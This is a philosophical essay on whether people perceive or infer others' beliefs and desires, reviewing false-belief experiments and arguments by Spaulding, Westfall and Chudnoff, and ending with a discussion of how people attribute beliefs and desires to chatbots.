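In 2010 Kovács and colleagues tested whether adults track someone's beliefs even when they have no reason to. Participants watched films in which a Smurf saw a ball roll behind a screen, where it either stayed or rolled away. While he was out of the room, the ball sometimes moved. When he returned, the screen dropped, and participants had to press a button as soon as they saw the ball. It was there half the time, whatever they had seen earlier. Participants were faster when they expected the ball to be there. When they didn't expect it, they were still faster if the Smurf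 would have expected it from what he had seen. This difference is the main evidence that they were tracking his belief.

Jonathan Phillips and colleagues ran 13 experiments on this task in 2015 and found a problem with its attention check, which required participants to press a key when the Smurf left. He left at different times in different films, and pressing a key can slow down the next press, so the check could explain the results without any belief tracking. When the researchers controlled the timing or removed the check, the responses no longer suggested that participants were tracking the Smurf's beliefs. But other researchers have repeated the original finding with different materials, and El Kaddouri and colleagues directly tested the attention-check explanation in 2020 and didn't find support for it.

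Ye, Fleming and Hamilton (2019), in *Spontaneous attribution of false beliefs in adults*, tried to avoid the problems with reaction times. In their version, a screen vanished to reveal a cube, and participants had to say whether it had a faint striped pattern on it. Beforehand, an actor had seen events that led her to expect the patterned cube to be there or not. Ye and colleagues used signal detection theory, which distinguishes how well people can detect something from how ready they are to say that it is there. Let *H* be the proportion of "yes" answers when the pattern is present, and *F* the proportion when it is absent. Then

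- sensitivity is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- the criterion is *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. If someone says "yes" to 75 per cent of the patterned cubes and 25 per cent of the plain ones, *d′* is about 1.3 and *c* is 0. If these figures rise to 83 and 35 per cent, *d′* is still about 1.3, but *c* falls to about −0.3. The person can't detect the pattern any better but has become readier to report it.

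In the planned analysis of 40 people, the actor's belief had no detectable effect on their sensitivity. They were slightly readier to say "yes" when she expected the cube, but the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.053, where the usual threshold is 0.05). In an exploratory analysis of 55 people, the estimated probability that her belief lowered their criterion for saying "yes" was 96 per cent. These 55 were also slower when she expected the cube, whereas the participants in Kovács's study had been faster when the Smurf expected the ball.

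Seow and Fleming had used a similar method with an avatar, and found that participants detected a faint pattern better when they knew that the avatar could see it too. So there is more evidence that our perception is affected by what another person sees than by what they believe. But even if beliefs had the same effect, this would show only that someone's belief can change how well we see a cube, not that we can see the belief.

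*Principles of belief acquisition. How we read other minds* (Pascarelli, Quarona and colleagues, 2023) reports six experiments that pose a different problem. In some of the films, the Smurf turned his back before the ball rolled away or returned, so he couldn't know where it ended up. In others, he watched from inside a plexiglass case that stopped him moving. Each experiment had 35 participants, and in three of the experiments the researchers occasionally asked whether the Smurf thought the ball was behind the screen. The table covers the films after which participants didn't expect the ball themselves. It shows how much faster they responded when a watching Smurf would have expected the ball than when he wouldn't have. Because the researchers made several comparisons, they required a p-value below 0.0125. The last column gives the proportion of answers about the Smurf's belief that would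 be correct if he had been watching.

| The Smurf | Questions about his belief? | Speed-up | p-value | Answers as if he had watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| watches the ball | no | 6% | below 0.001 | |
| has his back turned | no | 10% | below 0.001 | |
| watches from the case | no | 6% | 0.002 | |
| watches the ball | yes | 8% | 0.007 | 76% |
| has his back turned | yes | not significant | 0.045 | 61% |
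| watches from the case | yes | 5% | 0.010 | 74% |

The surprising result is in the second row, where people responded as if the Smurf had a belief about where the ball was, although he hadn't seen where it went. Apperly and Butterfill's theory also has difficulty explaining this, because on their account people normally register an object only where they have encountered it. Pascarelli and colleagues think participants were probably still mindreading, but by unfamiliar principles. For example, participants may have used a rough rule that people near an event usually know what happened.

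It seems at least as likely that the Smurf's beliefs did not cause the effect. If an effect remains when the belief is taken away, something else in the films may be causing it, or perhaps the key press that these experiments still required when he left. Pascarelli and colleagues acknowledge that their result may encourage this suspicion. They reply that people also answered questions about the Smurf's belief as if he had been watching, which is harder to explain by some irrelevant feature of the films. But when his back was turned, only 61 per cent of the answers fitted that pattern, and guessing would have produced 50 per cent. Oddly, in the films with the plexiglass case, when participants expected the ball themselves, they were slower if the Smurf expected it too.

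Other methods haven't resolved the matter. In 2007 Southgate and colleagues found that before a person reached for a ball, two-year-olds looked towards the box where the person falsely believed it was. But *Knowledge before Belief*, by Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues, lists several later failed attempts to repeat or extend key findings about infants' grasp of beliefs. It also describes an experiment by Dungan and Saxe in which adults did a distracting task while predicting where someone would look for an object. The adults made systematic errors if the person had a false belief, but not if the person knew where the object was. This suggests that tracking false beliefs takes a kind of effort that seeing usually doesn't.

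Suppose people do track the Smurf's belief automatically. He looks the same when he returns whether or not he expects the ball to be there, so participants have to rely on what they saw earlier. The process could still be perceptual, since vision can also keep track of a ball that has rolled behind a screen. But the ball was visible before it disappeared, and it isn't clear that the belief was ever visible.

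### Knowledge, belief and desire

Phillips and colleagues argue that representing what people know is more basic than representing what they believe, so psychologists have paid too much attention to belief. In one experiment, chimpanzees competing for food took account of whether a rival had seen where the food ended up, but they treated a rival with a false belief like one who was ignorant. Children usually pass tests about who knows what at the age of three, and tests of false belief at four or later.

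Adults are also faster to judge whether someone in a story "knows" something than whether she "thinks" it. French speakers show the same difference, even though the French word for "think" is more common than the word for "know". If we had to work out that someone believes something before we could work out that she knows it, judgements about knowledge should take longer.

We can also recognise that someone knows something without knowing it ourselves. In another experiment, chimpanzees and bonobos saw that a person had watched food go into one of two containers, but they couldn't see which container it was. They then preferred the container that the person reached for. Similarly, an onlooker who watches Ana walk straight to a cupboard may take her to know where the glasses are, even if he doesn't know himself. This kind of attribution may be easy partly because it leaves out what she knows.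 So even if it is perceptual, that wouldn't show that the onlooker can perceive what Ana believes about the glasses.

Westra and Nagel think that knowledge is easier to attribute than belief because it doesn't require a separate picture of the world. But deAlwis objects that desires require one too. If Saritha wants the Celtics to win and Chandra wants them to lose, an observer has to represent two outcomes that can't both happen. Yet children who fail false-belief tests can attribute incompatible desires, and adults infer desires quickly and spontaneously. One could reply that young children use a simpler notion, such as liking, but they would still have to distinguish what they like from what someone else likes.

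deAlwis suggests that knowledge and desires are easier to attribute because they are more obvious from what people do, whereas beliefs require more difficult inferences. This fits the case of Ana's reach, which shows what she is after more clearly than what she believes about it. But being obvious from an action isn't the same as being visible in it. The explanation would work equally well if we inferred both desires and beliefs, and simply found desires easier to infer.

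### Carruthers on concepts in perception

Most of these experiments are designed to separate perceiving from thinking. In 2015 the philosopher Peter Carruthers argued from the architecture of the mind that concepts can be part of perception. When we attend to something, the brain makes visual information about it available to many other systems, including those for memory, reasoning and speech. Systems that classify things can work fast enough for their results to be attached to this information and made available with it. We therefore see an animal as a dog, without first seeing a furry shape and then deciding what it is. Carruthers thinks we can see people as having mental states in the same way. He doesn't need a separate fast system to explain this, since he holds that quick and reflective mindreading use the same basic resources.

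This makes it plausible that the concept of wanting could become part of the onlooker's experience of Ana. But the argument sets few limits on what we can see. If the onlooker thinks quickly enough of the beer as the last one from Ghent, that concept could presumably become part of his experience too.

In reply, Westfall accepts much of this picture but denies that visual experience presents mental states. Perception may produce judgements as well as experiences, and a judgement can accompany an experience without describing how anything looks. The onlooker's judgement that Ana wants the bottle could then come directly from his perceptual system, even though he doesn't see her desire.

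## If attitudes are not seen, must they be inferred?

Westfall suggests that the onlooker's perceptual system can supply the judgement that Ana wants the bottle without showing him her desire. If so, he hasn't seen the desire. It is less clear whether he has inferred it, because few people on either side of the debate have tried to define inference.

### Five meanings of "inference"

Spaulding lists five things people mean by "inference", from broadest to narrowest. Suppose the onlooker sees Ana reach for a bottle and immediately thinks she wants a beer.

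1. An inference may be any unconscious computation. In this sense he makes inferences just by seeing her arm, because his visual system has to work out edges and distances.
2. It may be mental processing that follows Bayesian principles. He infers in this sense if his brain weighs a desire for beer against a desire for juice by how well each fits the reach.
3. It may be processing that uses information from beyond the senses, such as his memory that Ana likes beer.
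4. It may be processing with premises and a conclusion. He might move, perhaps unconsciously, from the thought that she is reaching for a beer and the thought that people who do this usually want one to the thought that she wants one.
5. It may be conscious deliberation with explicit premises, in which case he infers only if he stops to reason it out.

Suppose psychologists find out exactly what happened in the onlooker's head. His brain processed several possible desires, and his memory of Ana's tastes determined which one he took her to have, but he used no premises and did no conscious reasoning. A critic of direct perception who counts any use of memory as inference will say that he inferred her desire, while a defender who thinks that inferences need premises will say that he didn't. Since they agree about what happened, they disagree only about whether to call it inference.

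Spaulding thinks that much of the actual debate is like this. Albert Newen, Anna Welpinghus and Georg Juckel, for example, argued that we don't always infer emotions, because infants can recognise them, because recognition can be automatic and unconscious, and because it involves brain areas outside the prefrontal cortex. Spaulding replies that this tells against conscious deliberation, which hardly any critic of direct perception had in mind. (The point about infants is doubtful anyway. Newborn babies cry when they hear other babies cry, but they may be catching the distress without recognising it.)

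Spaulding concludes that nobody can declare one of the five meanings of "inference" correct without begging the question. That seems too pessimistic, because some of them are more useful than others for a given purpose. If every computation is an inference, we infer the presence of coffee cups as well as other people's desires, and inference is not special to how we understand minds. The meaning that requires premises is the most useful for explaining what justifies the onlooker's judgement, because the justification depends on how good the premises are.

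### Direct perception with a theory of mind

According to the *theory-theory*, people understand one another by using a body of knowledge about how beliefs, desires and actions are related, much as scientists use a theory. Defenders of direct perception usually treat the theory-theory as a rival. Lavelle (2012), in *Theory-Theory and the Direct Perception of Mental States*, argues that whether the two views conflict depends on how strong a claim these defenders are making.

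The claim comes from the philosopher Shaun Gallagher, who distinguishes "smart" perception from the less smart kind. When he looks at his car, he sees his car, not a red mass that he then identifies. If it had been wrecked in an accident, he might have to work out from a few clues that it was his. Gallagher thinks our perception of other people is usually smart, so we see someone reaching for a cake and not just a hand moving towards it.

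On the weak version of this view, our conscious experience of other people already includes information about their mental states, so we don't need a further step to work them out. Lavelle points out that a theory-theorist can agree, because we may apply the theory before the experience occurs. A doctor who knows about viruses can look at a patient's arm and immediately see shingles, where the patient sees only red spots. The doctor needs a theory to see this, but doesn't first see the spots and then apply the theory to them.

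The strong version adds that the unconscious processes behind the experience aren't theory-like or inferential either. Lavelle objects with an argument that Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made in 1981. The light that reaches our eyes is rarely enough to identify what we are looking at, so the visual system has to draw on other information. With people, the problem arises twice, because a movement is rarely enough to identify what the person wants either.

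Defenders of the strong version reply that mirror neurons register the purpose of an action automatically, and they cite the experiment with the hand, the cup and the tea things. Lavelle asks us to imagine a visitor from a society where people throw their first cup of tea over their shoulder. The visitor would see the same grasp but expect a different action to follow. So either the mirror neurons have access to knowledge of local customs or another part of the brain supplies it, and Lavelle thinks both cases must involve inference.

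Lavelle's example of the visitor shows that observers use information that isn't in the scene. It is a good reply to Gallagher, who claimed that mirror neurons work without "an extra cognitive step, a simulation or an inference". But using extra information counts as inference only in one of the broader senses. Someone who thinks that inferences need premises could accept everything Lavelle says about the visitor and still deny that the visitor infers anything. Followers of Gibson, such as Meyer and Baggs, would dispute that the information is missing from the scene, because they think the light contains far more information than Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed.

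Even the weak version does not settle whether the mental state itself is visible. Lavelle contrasts shingles with neutrinos, which physicists detect by the radiation that neutrinos produce in heavy water. Many philosophers would say that the physicists observe the radiation and infer the neutrinos, however well they know the theory. Lavelle does not decide whether mental states are more like shingles or neutrinos, but suggests that seeing a movement as a reach could amount to seeing a psychological state, since nobody reaches for a thing without having some interest in it. This is fairly plausible for Ana's desire for the bottle, but less so for her belief that there is beer in the closed fridge, since she could make the same movements if she only hoped to find some.

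### Lyons's test for basic beliefs

Spaulding's own solution is to ask whether our beliefs about other people's minds can be *basic perceptual beliefs*, instead of arguing about the word "inference". A basic perceptual belief is one that a perceptual system produces and that needs no support from other beliefs. For example, if you look at your desk and believe that there is a cup on it, you don't need to justify this by appealing to your other beliefs.

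The philosopher Jack Lyons supplies the test. Lyons (2010), in *Precis of perception and basic beliefs*, summarises his view that a belief is perceptual because of the system that produced it. A perceptual system must meet four conditions:

- Its lowest-level inputs come from the sense organs.
- The person has no direct voluntary control over the inputs to any part of it.
- None of the representations between its inputs and its output is a conscious belief.
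- It developed normally, through a combination of learning and innate constraints.

In applying the test, Spaulding also requires that the system doesn't base its output on other beliefs. For the condition about control, Spaulding counts shutting one's eyes as indirect control. People have direct control over an input if they can deliberate about whether it is relevant to what they are trying to decide.

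The conditions don't mention conscious experience, and Lyons thinks that a zombie, an imaginary being without experiences, could have justified perceptual beliefs if its perceptual systems were reliable. Spaulding says that basic perceptual beliefs capture the main commitments of direct perception. But Scheler and Krueger most wanted to defend the claim that another person's joy or anger is present in what we experience, and the conditions don't require this. An onlooker could have a basic perceptual belief that Ana is angry even if her anger made no difference to how she looked to him.

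An *occurrent* emotion, such as a sudden feeling of disgust, passes the test. It involves a judgement, a feeling and a bodily response. Only the bodily response is visible, but a wrinkled nose is usually enough for an observer to recognise disgust. The brain systems that recognise the expression start from visual input and work involuntarily, without using the observer's beliefs about the disgusted person. *Dispositional* emotions, such as Dan's jealousy, fail the test because an observer can deliberate about how Dan would behave in other situations.

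Spaulding divides intentions into three kinds. A *future-directed* intention is a plan for later, such as voting on election day. A *present* intention is a plan for now, such as eating a piece of cake. *Motor* intentions guide the movements that carry out the plan, such as grasping the fork and pulling the plate closer. Future-directed intentions fail the test because an observer has to rely on other beliefs, for instance that the person usually votes and cares about this election. Present intentions fail too, because someone who takes hold of a piece of cake might be about to eat it, serve it or move it, and an observer works out which by thinking about the situation. Only motor intentions pass, because the mirror neuron system responds to a grasp automatically and without using beliefs.

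So the onlooker can have a basic perceptual belief that Ana is grasping the bottle, or that she is annoyed when it slips, but not that she means to drink the beer. Spaulding thinks beliefs are among the worst candidates for direct perception, since no particular behaviour goes with them and the observer has to rely on other beliefs. *On Direct Social Perception* doesn't test desires separately, although it opens with someone seeing that a friend wants some cake. But if the onlooker can't have a basic belief that Ana intends to drink, he presumably can't have one that she wants to, since she could reach for the bottle in the same way whether or not she did.

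Spaulding thinks this result poses a dilemma for defenders of direct perception, who, as Herschbach notes, have mostly confined their claims to emotions and intentions. If they mean motor intentions, even a modern follower of Descartes could agree with them, but if they mean present- or future-directed intentions, they are almost certainly wrong.

### Can an observer's doubts settle the matter?

The weakest part of this argument is the step from the claim that an observer can deliberate to the claim that he does. You can also wonder whether a scowl is genuine, and settle it by thinking about the person's situation, but Spaulding doesn't conclude that we never have basic beliefs about anger. Lyons allows that a single system may use other beliefs on one occasion and not on another. So whether the onlooker's belief about Ana is basic depends on how he formed it this time, and we can't tell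 that from the fact that he could have reasoned about it.

Spaulding considers a similar objection about the reviewer who couldn't help seeing a black teenager as about to mug him. Spaulding replies that the reviewer couldn't shake his sense of danger, but could change his mind about the teenager's intention by thinking about what the teenager was doing. However, people can also change their minds about the lengths of the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion by measuring them. Being able to revise a belief by reflecting on it doesn't show that we reached it that way.

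The line between motor and present intentions is also hard to draw, as Spaulding admits. People who watch one shape pursue another on a screen can hardly help seeing a chase. Chasing seems to be a plan for now, which would make it a present intention, so at least one present intention would pass the test. Spaulding is inclined to count it as a motor intention instead. If chasing is a motor intention, going for a particular bottle should probably count as one too.

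There is a better argument for Spaulding's conclusion about desires and beliefs. As the two-shelves example showed, an onlooker may be unable to tell from Ana's reach which drink she wants unless he has some idea of where she thinks the drinks are. If he gets this from his beliefs about her, his judgement rests on those beliefs and isn't basic. But a perceptual system might store such information in some other form and apply it without drawing on his beliefs. Lyons says that if science discovers a system of the right kind for attributing mental states to other people, we should accept its outputs as basic even if this strikes us as wrong. The Smurf experiments tested for something of this sort, but the results don't clearly show it.

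### Westfall on judging more than we see

Westfall begins with philosophers' opposite intuitions about whether we can perceive other minds. Carruthers writes that we can seemingly just see someone's anger or fear, while H. H. Price found the idea of perceiving another mind "extremely paradoxical". Westfall thinks that those who find the idea paradoxical have noticed that visual experience doesn't present mental states, and that those who say we just see anger have noticed that experience can justify us in thinking someone is angry without help from our other beliefs. The two points seem to conflict only if we assume that experience can't directly justify more than it presents.

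Westfall adds that this explains why philosophers have a special problem about other minds but not about dogs. If anger were as visible as a dog, we would expect people to be no more sceptical about anger than about dogs. But people's intuitions may instead conflict because they mean different things by "see" and "infer", or because a fast inference feels like seeing. So Westfall also needs to show that experience can justify more than it presents, and that we don't infer other people's feelings.

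Westfall argues that what an experience justifies depends on what the perceiver can recognise. The main example is Marianna, a scientist who grew up in a black and white room and knows all the physics of colour. She then enters a room full of coloured objects, none of which has a typical colour that would help her tell which colour is which. When she looks at a red vase, she can have the same experience as anyone else, and she can wonder whether the vase is red, but her experience doesn't justify her in believing that it is. Someone who had read everything about Joshua trees except what they look like would be in the same position in front of one. Both lack a *recognitional capacity*, an ability to go from a certain kind of experience to the right judgement. Westfall concludes that, for a perceiver with the right capacity, an experience may justify more than it presents.

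The examples establish only part of this, namely that having the right thing in view isn't enough unless you can recognise it. They don't show that the ability to recognise something is enough when it isn't in view. Westfall also grants that not every habit of judgement is a recognitional capacity, since someone who takes everyone with a moustache to be clever can't recognise cleverness. Until we know what separates a capacity from a habit, we can't tell what such capacities let us recognise.

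The argument against inference is stronger. To infer from a man's face that he is afraid, you would need beliefs about what frightened faces look like. Knowing that expressions of fear indicate fear doesn't help if you can't tell which expressions those are. You may know that frightened people widen their eyes, but people in many other states do too. Our beliefs about faces are also often wrong. For instance, people are surprised to learn how well most of us can recognise an emotion from the eyes alone. If we relied on beliefs like these, we ought to be much worse at recognising emotions than we are.

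Westfall contrasts this with a driver who glances at the fuel gauge and immediately thinks that the car needs petrol. The driver makes a real inference, however quick, because the thought rests on a belief about what the gauge shows. One might object that an ability to recognise fear must also depend on stored information about faces. Westfall replies that vision relies on stored information too, and that only a transition between states made up of concepts is an inference. This is close to the sense of "inference" that requires premises.

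Nearly all of Westfall's examples are emotions, and it is doubtful whether the argument extends to beliefs. Suppose Ana takes the bottle opener from its hook and walks towards the closed fridge. Her brother immediately thinks, "She believes there's beer in the fridge." Westfall's view allows that he may have learned to recognise this belief in her, as he has learned to recognise when she is annoyed. But his judgement is much more like the driver's, because he can easily say why he thinks she expects to find beer, whereas he would find it hard to say what about her face tells him that she is annoyed. She has the opener, she is heading for the fridge, and she went shopping yesterday.

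### Chudnoff's stricter condition

Chudnoff (2018), in *Epistemic Elitism and Other Minds*, nearly reverses Westfall's position. He thinks visual experience represents some mental states but doesn't immediately justify us in believing that people are in them.

In Chudnoff's main example, you are walking with a friend when a dolphin surfaces noisily. Her jaw drops, she turns towards the noise and reaches for the camera around her neck. You know straight away that she is surprised, that she sees the dolphin and that she intends to grab the camera. Chudnoff thinks all of this is part of your experience. Besides the aftereffects of looking at faces, his evidence includes findings that angry faces stand out in a crowd, and that people are slower to name the emotion on a face if the name of a different emotion is written across it. These effects are hard to explain if we simply use reasoning to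 work out emotions from faces, though as with the aftereffects, people may be responding to the expression and not to the emotion.

To explain why such an experience doesn't immediately justify beliefs about your friend's mind, Chudnoff compares two pictures. In one, a bar hides the middle of a dog. In the other, a square hides part of an irregular blob. Both the dog and the blob look as if they continue behind the obstacle in a particular way. Chudnoff holds that you are justified in believing this only about the dog, because you know what shape dogs are. Your justification for believing this about the dog therefore depends on your other beliefs, even though your experience represents the hidden part.

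He concludes that an experience immediately justifies a belief only if it meets a further condition, which he calls the *Presentational Constraint*. The experience must make the belief seem true, and it must also seem to make you aware of whatever would make it true. You are aware of something, in his sense, when it affects what your experience is like, it stands out from its surroundings, and you can think of it simply as "that". You are aware of the dog's tail in this sense, but not of its hidden middle. Similarly, you are aware of your friend's gaze but not of her seeing the dolphin, because you can pick out her seeing only as the state that goes with that gaze.

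Chudnoff thinks that you needn't infer what your friend sees or feels. On his view, you are aware of *bodily manifestations* of her mental states, such as a facial expression of surprise, and each manifestation is a whole with the mental state as one part. (On the constitution view, by contrast, the behaviour is part of the mental state.) Your experience immediately justifies the belief that this is an expression of surprise. Since nobody can have an expression of surprise without being surprised, it also justifies the belief that she is surprised, but only by way of the belief about her expression. You needn't reason your way to either belief, because you just take your experience at face value. So one belief can depend on another for its justification without being inferred from it.

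It isn't clear why the expression of surprise should pass a test that surprise fails. If surprise is the hidden part of the whole, it seems to be like the dog's middle, and the belief that it is there should depend on background knowledge of faces. Chudnoff points out that we see how far away things are from cues such as faded colours, even though most people have never heard of these cues, so we needn't know the cues to be aware of what they indicate. This helps with the worry that we know too little about faces, but it doesn't explain why the test should give different results for the dog and the expression.

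His pictures also don't show whether he or Westfall is right. Westfall could say that people have a capacity to recognise how dogs continue behind bars but no such capacity for irregular blobs. The two could agree about who is justified in believing what, but they would disagree about whether your familiarity with dogs is a further belief that supports your judgement or part of your ability to make it. It is hard to think of an example that would settle this.

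Chudnoff's account can explain how Ana's brother knows that she is annoyed, since he can see that her scowl is an annoyed one. It could explain how he knows that she believes there is beer in the fridge only by treating her walk across the kitchen as a manifestation of that belief. None of the evidence Chudnoff cites concerns beliefs, and Ana's brother has to rely on what he knows about the opener and the shopping to tell whether she believes there is beer or only hopes so.

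The nearly empty milk carton is a more promising case, because Ana's brother may need no beliefs about her to recognise that she is lifting it as if it were heavy. The case might even pass Spaulding's test, since a motor intention settles how hard to lift. But he would know only that she expected the carton to be heavy. To know that she believed it was full of milk, he would have to rely on his knowledge of cartons and of what she knows about them.

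## What do these arguments imply about seeing beliefs and desires in AI systems?

Ana's brother could tell how heavy she expected the carton to be because he saw her brace her arm. Someone using a chatbot usually has only text to go on, but the text can state an attitude and its content in full, as when a chatbot replies, "I think the shop shuts at ten," or, "I want to make sure you catch your train." With people, we can often see that someone is in some state of mind but have trouble telling what it is about. With a chatbot, we can easily get the content from the text, but it is hard to tell whether the chatbot has any attitude toward it.

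Most chatbots run on *large language models*, programs trained on vast amounts of text to continue a passage one fragment at a time. Further training prepares them for conversation and for tasks such as writing software. Surveys and experiments can show how readily people attribute beliefs and desires to these programs, but not whether people are right to do so.

### How often, and on what cues?

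Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, describes a study that asked people how likely ChatGPT was to have conscious experiences. About two thirds gave a probability above zero, though that includes anyone who answered one per cent. In a later survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, about a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot was sentient or conscious. They seemed to give less weight to expressions of sympathy than to signs that the chatbot was adapting, such as a gradual change of tone or an unprompted question that suggested curiosity. Arabic speakers were much more sceptical about machine consciousness, and southern Europeans were more open to it.

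Someone could think that a chatbot wants things without thinking it is conscious, so these figures don't tell us how many people attribute desires to chatbots. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) distinguishes attributing experience, such as emotions, from attributing intelligence, such as reasoning and planning. But the cues are suggestive, since asking an unprompted question is what someone would do if they wanted to know the answer.

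In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked people directly whether language models have intentions. They assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch one of three short videos or none. The videos presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and the researchers kept them as similar as they could in other respects. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired. Those who saw the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups. The machine and tool videos did not raise the ratings, though they did affect other attitudes, such as trust. The researchers found the same pattern nine months later with 604 people.

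So less than five minutes of description can change how much of a mind people attribute to a language model, even though the model stays the same. However, people can rate language models as highly capable of having intentions without attributing a particular intention to any chatbot, such as the intention to help them catch a train.

### Seeing, pretending and judging

The participants in these experiments made judgements about language models in general. They were not shown a reply that they could see as expressing understanding. A conversation might be different, because a reply can suddenly strike the user as coming from someone who has understood.

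In *Noosemia*, De Santis and Rizzi (2025) coin that word, from the Greek for "mind" and "sign", for a pattern of experience in which a user attributes mental states, intentions and an inner life to a generative AI system because of how it uses language. Surprise contributes to it, as does the user's inability to work out how the system produced its answer. One of their examples is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who described giving GPT-5 a question he didn't fully understand and sitting back in astonishment at the answer. De Santis and Rizzi compare such users to the audience at a magic show, who know there is a trick but are enchanted anyway. They distinguish noosemia from the "Eliza effect", named after a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what people typed. Many users credited Eliza with understanding, but today's systems can sustain that impression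 through a far wider range of conversation.

Noosemia resembles the dawning of an aspect in some ways. The words on the screen don't change when the user is struck by them, and the impression can fade, which De Santis and Rizzi call "a-noosemia". But noosemia depends on not knowing how the system works, whereas someone who knows exactly how an artist drew the duck-rabbit can still see the rabbit. The shapes in Heider and Simmel's film seem to flee because of how they move, while a chatbot seems to want something mostly because of what its words mean. If Voltolini is right that we don't perceive meanings, we are even less likely to perceive the chatbot's apparent desire. De Santis and Rizzi call their work exploratory and offer no way of measuring noosemia, so they describe the experience but provide little evidence about the process behind it.

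Some users may only be pretending that chatbots have beliefs and desires. Krueger and Osler think that users adopt a "fictionalist stance" towards chatbots that imitate people who have died (*Communing with the Dead Online*). Shevlin similarly distinguishes *ironic* attributions, like those we make to characters in a novel, from *unironic* ones, which people mean literally and would stand by on reflection. What people will risk can help us tell the two apart. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, evidently meant it literally when he declared in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was conscious, since he sought a lawyer to represent its interests and lost his job. Shevlin also doubts that pretence is stable when companies design chatbots to seem human, since people who begin by playing along may come to mean what they say.

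The common finding that people attribute mental states to artificial systems they acknowledge have none is harder to classify. *The Embodied Hijack* (2026) cites a systematic review in which people consistently did this with beliefs, intentions and goals, especially when the systems used language and responded to people's actions. *‘Turing Animism’ and the Disenchantment of Social Cognition* (2026) likewise describes users who form social bonds with language models while knowing that nobody is there.

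This could be like the Müller-Lyer illusion, which persists even when people know it is an illusion, or it could be pretence. Or people may be using "believes" and "wants" in an undemanding sense, as a driver does who says that the satnav thinks she is in a field, in which case they aren't contradicting themselves. The findings fit all three explanations. If a chatbot's apparent beliefs interfered with a task to which they were irrelevant, as the avatar's view did when people were counting discs, that would be better evidence of a perceptual process. Until someone shows this, the simplest explanation is that people interpret a chatbot's words as they would a stranger's letter, and differ in how seriously they take the result.

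### An attitude towards a soul

Wittgenstein's remark that his attitude to a friend is "an attitude towards a soul" suggests that none of these three descriptions may fit. We usually treat our friends as people without seeing them *as* having minds, pretending that they do or concluding that they do. In a 2025 paper on grieving for a chatbot, S. Williams asks whether people can have this attitude to chatbots. According to Beran (2026), in *Alone Together*, Williams argues that relating to a chatbot as a person is only a derivative, "parasitic" case of this attitude.

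A user who misses a chatbot after its developer has withdrawn it is probably like a child comforting a doll. Wittgenstein says that we speak of a doll's pain only in a secondary sense, and nobody could play this game without first learning to respond to pain in people and animals. Similarly, the user draws on what they learned from missing people, though their grief may be quite real. But knowing where an attitude came from doesn't settle whether it is appropriate, so someone who thinks that chatbots have beliefs could accept that our attitude towards them derives from how we respond to people and animals.

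*Alone Together* is mostly about trust and isn't a reply to Williams, but Beran notes that some of its points are close to Williams's. Beran kept asking ChatGPT for songs with "melancholic euphoria", giving "Pack Yr Romantic Mind" by Stereolab as an example. The suggestions, such as Radiohead's "Karma Police", mostly missed the point. A friend's suggestions might have been no better, but friends struggling to describe something together can laugh at a bad idea, urge each other to be clearer and discover something they both like. ChatGPT can also produce a request to be clearer, but Beran thinks it wouldn't really be urging anyone to do anything, because urging requires a relationship of trust in which people can respond to each other's demands or let each other down. Beran claims that "it is we who still seem to be lacking" the concepts and imagination to adopt an attitude towards a soul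 in the case of chatbots, and doesn't conclude that they have no minds.

This account convincingly explains why talking to a chatbot can feel lonely, and it would also explain why some users find it easy to stop taking a chatbot seriously. It is less helpful for deciding whether to attribute a particular attitude, since someone playing poker with strangers may trust none of them and still know that they all want to win.

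Mollema (2024), in *Social AI and The Equation of Wittgenstein's Language User With Calvino's Literature*, quotes the philosopher Martin Stokhof's suggestion that if we grow up with AI much as we grow up with other people, we will have the same attitudes to both. Mollema accepts that language models use language in Wittgenstein's sense, but regards attributing psychological states to them as a "functionalist temptation". On Mollema's view, such attributions make sense only for something that, like a living thing, has a body and maintains itself. This is plausible for hunger and pain, but it is harder to see why a system would have to maintain itself to believe that a shop shuts at ten.

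### What stands behind the words?

Theories of direct perception give little support to the idea that users see a chatbot's attitudes. Krueger's evidence that a scowl is part of anger comes from how people's faces affect their feelings, and a chatbot has no face. In Stout's comparison, a user sees only the signature, not the act of signing. A chatbot that speaks aloud has a tone of voice, but developers can make a voice sound as confident as they like, so users can learn little from the tone unless it depends on how likely the answer is to be right.

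Ana's remark about the shop can express her belief if she is sincere, but on the *role-play* interpretation, a chatbot's remarks are more like an actor's lines. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds set out this interpretation in *Nature* in 2023. A language model has learned from novels, interviews and arguments on the internet, so it can continue a text in the voice of almost any character. The helpful assistant that most users meet is one such character. On this view, when the assistant says it wants to help, the wish belongs to the character, as the ambition in *Macbeth* belongs to Macbeth and not to the actor playing him.

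They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot says it has thought of an object and answers the user's questions about it. When the user gives up, it names an object that fits all its answers. But if the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. A person who played honestly would have had one object in mind from the start. Someone who watched the game and thought, "It's thinking of a toaster," would have been wrong even if the chatbot went on to say "toaster", because nothing had determined which object it would name until then. The example applies less neatly to newer models that write notes before they answer, since a model that has written "toaster" in its notes can keep to that choice. So the example shows that some natural attributions to chatbots are false, but not that all of them are.

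Shevlin objects that comparisons with role-play usually presuppose an agent who is playing the role. An actor playing Macbeth doesn't want the Scottish crown, but he does want to perform well, and he believes there is an audience. If a language model plays an assistant, we can ask what the model itself wants. Defenders of the role-play view can reply that there is no player, only a process that continues texts. But then they are no longer relying on the comparison with actors, and they need some other reason to think that such a process can't have aims.

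Shevlin thinks it is too quick to conclude that a language model lacks beliefs and desires because it is "just" predicting the next word, since we can describe the same system at several levels. A complete account of the cells in Ana's brain wouldn't make it false that she wants a beer. Shevlin allows that some psychological concepts are "deep", meaning that whether they apply depends on how a system works inside, but treats belief and desire as "shallow" concepts that depend much less on this. Consciousness may well be harder. Shanahan (2025) concludes that trying to describe subjective time and selfhood for a disembodied AI system "stretches the language of consciousness to breaking point".

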